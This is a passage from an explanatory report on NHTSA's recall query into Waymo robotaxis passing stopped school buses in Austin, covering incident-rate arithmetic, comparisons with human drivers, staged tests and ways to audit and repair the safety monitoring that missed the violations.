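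NHTSA has closed its first evaluation and opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA will look for the causes of the incidents that followed the fix. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not yet establish that the remedy failed.

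The incident rate may have fallen even though most incidents came after the fix, because the period before the fix lasted only about 13 school weeks and the period since has been much longer. If there were 19 incidents in those 13 weeks and 25 in the next 36, for example, most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen by about half. The public can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

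Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between then and early November, when the query opened. If the claim is true and the cars met about as many buses as before, the rate in Austin is probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was. That would be a large improvement, but it could have come from changes Waymo made after November 2025, so it would not show that the original fix was enough.

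#### The comparison with human drivers

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that there had been no collisions in these incidents and that the company's safety around school buses was "superior to human drivers". Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record of passing school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

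The bus cameras allow a partial check. They record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 190 in a school week. Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 a week in the autumn of 2025, about 0.8% of that total. If they made up less than 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped buses, they did worse than average. At 0.1% of that traffic, their rate would have been about eight times the average. Investigators cannot confirm either claim without knowing Waymo's share of that traffic, and even a favourable comparison would not show that a particular repair had worked.

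#### Whose data to use

Waymo said the update had "meaningfully improved" its cars' performance around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. A company that judges its own repair may be using the same monitoring that missed the problem. Reviewers should therefore measure success with data the company does not control, such as footage from the bus cameras. But the cameras cover only one city and cannot show how often Waymo's cars stopped correctly. Reviewers would need Waymo's logs for that, and could check them against the footage.

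A staged test is weak evidence that a repair worked. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed the test. If a car fails once in 1,000 encounters, there is a 90% chance that even 100 staged encounters will show no failure. An empty parking lot also lacks the passing traffic that was present on 12 January.

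Before a repair goes in, the company and the people at risk can agree which incidents to count, whose records to use, how many school weeks to cover, and what result would mean taking the cars off the road. Otherwise each side can pick a period that supports its view.

### Repairing the monitor

The company also has to repair the monitoring that missed the harm. For each indicator, reviewers can ask what it would show if the harm were happening now.

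| Indicator | Reading if a car has just passed a loading bus |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Almost always still zero |
| Citations in a city without bus cameras | Probably still zero |
| Citations in Austin | One more, once somebody has reviewed the footage |
| Violations among buses that the car recognised | No change if the car failed to recognise this one |

The last row describes how a company can miss failures if it counts them using the system's own labels. If Waymo's records treated the agent's "No" as correct, the 12 January encounter would have looked like an ordinary stop.

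Engineers can then inject known faults. They feed the monitor recordings of real violations, without warning the staff on duty, and check that an alert reaches someone who can act on it. In Ohio in 2003, sending one made-up line failure through the restarted alarm program would have shown that it was still frozen, which the startup diagnostics missed. Even a monitor that catches all 24 of Austin's recorded violations could miss up to about 12% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level, and it may miss more of a kind that nobody has recorded.

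Audits of randomly chosen normal cases can find those other kinds. If reviewers watch 300 encounters that the monitor passed and find no violations, the true violation rate among such encounters is probably below 1%. But Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so a 1% rate could still mean dozens of violations a week. For rare harms, reviewers should concentrate on cases where harm was possible, such as every time a car moved near a stopped bus. They should get the buses' positions from the school district, because the cars' own records would leave out any bus they failed to recognise.

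The monitor also needs an alarm for missing data. If a fleet normally logs 40 school buses on a weekday morning and one day logs none, either the schools are closed or the cars have stopped recognising buses. A count of violations would be zero in both cases, so the alarm has to compare the number of buses logged with the district's timetable.
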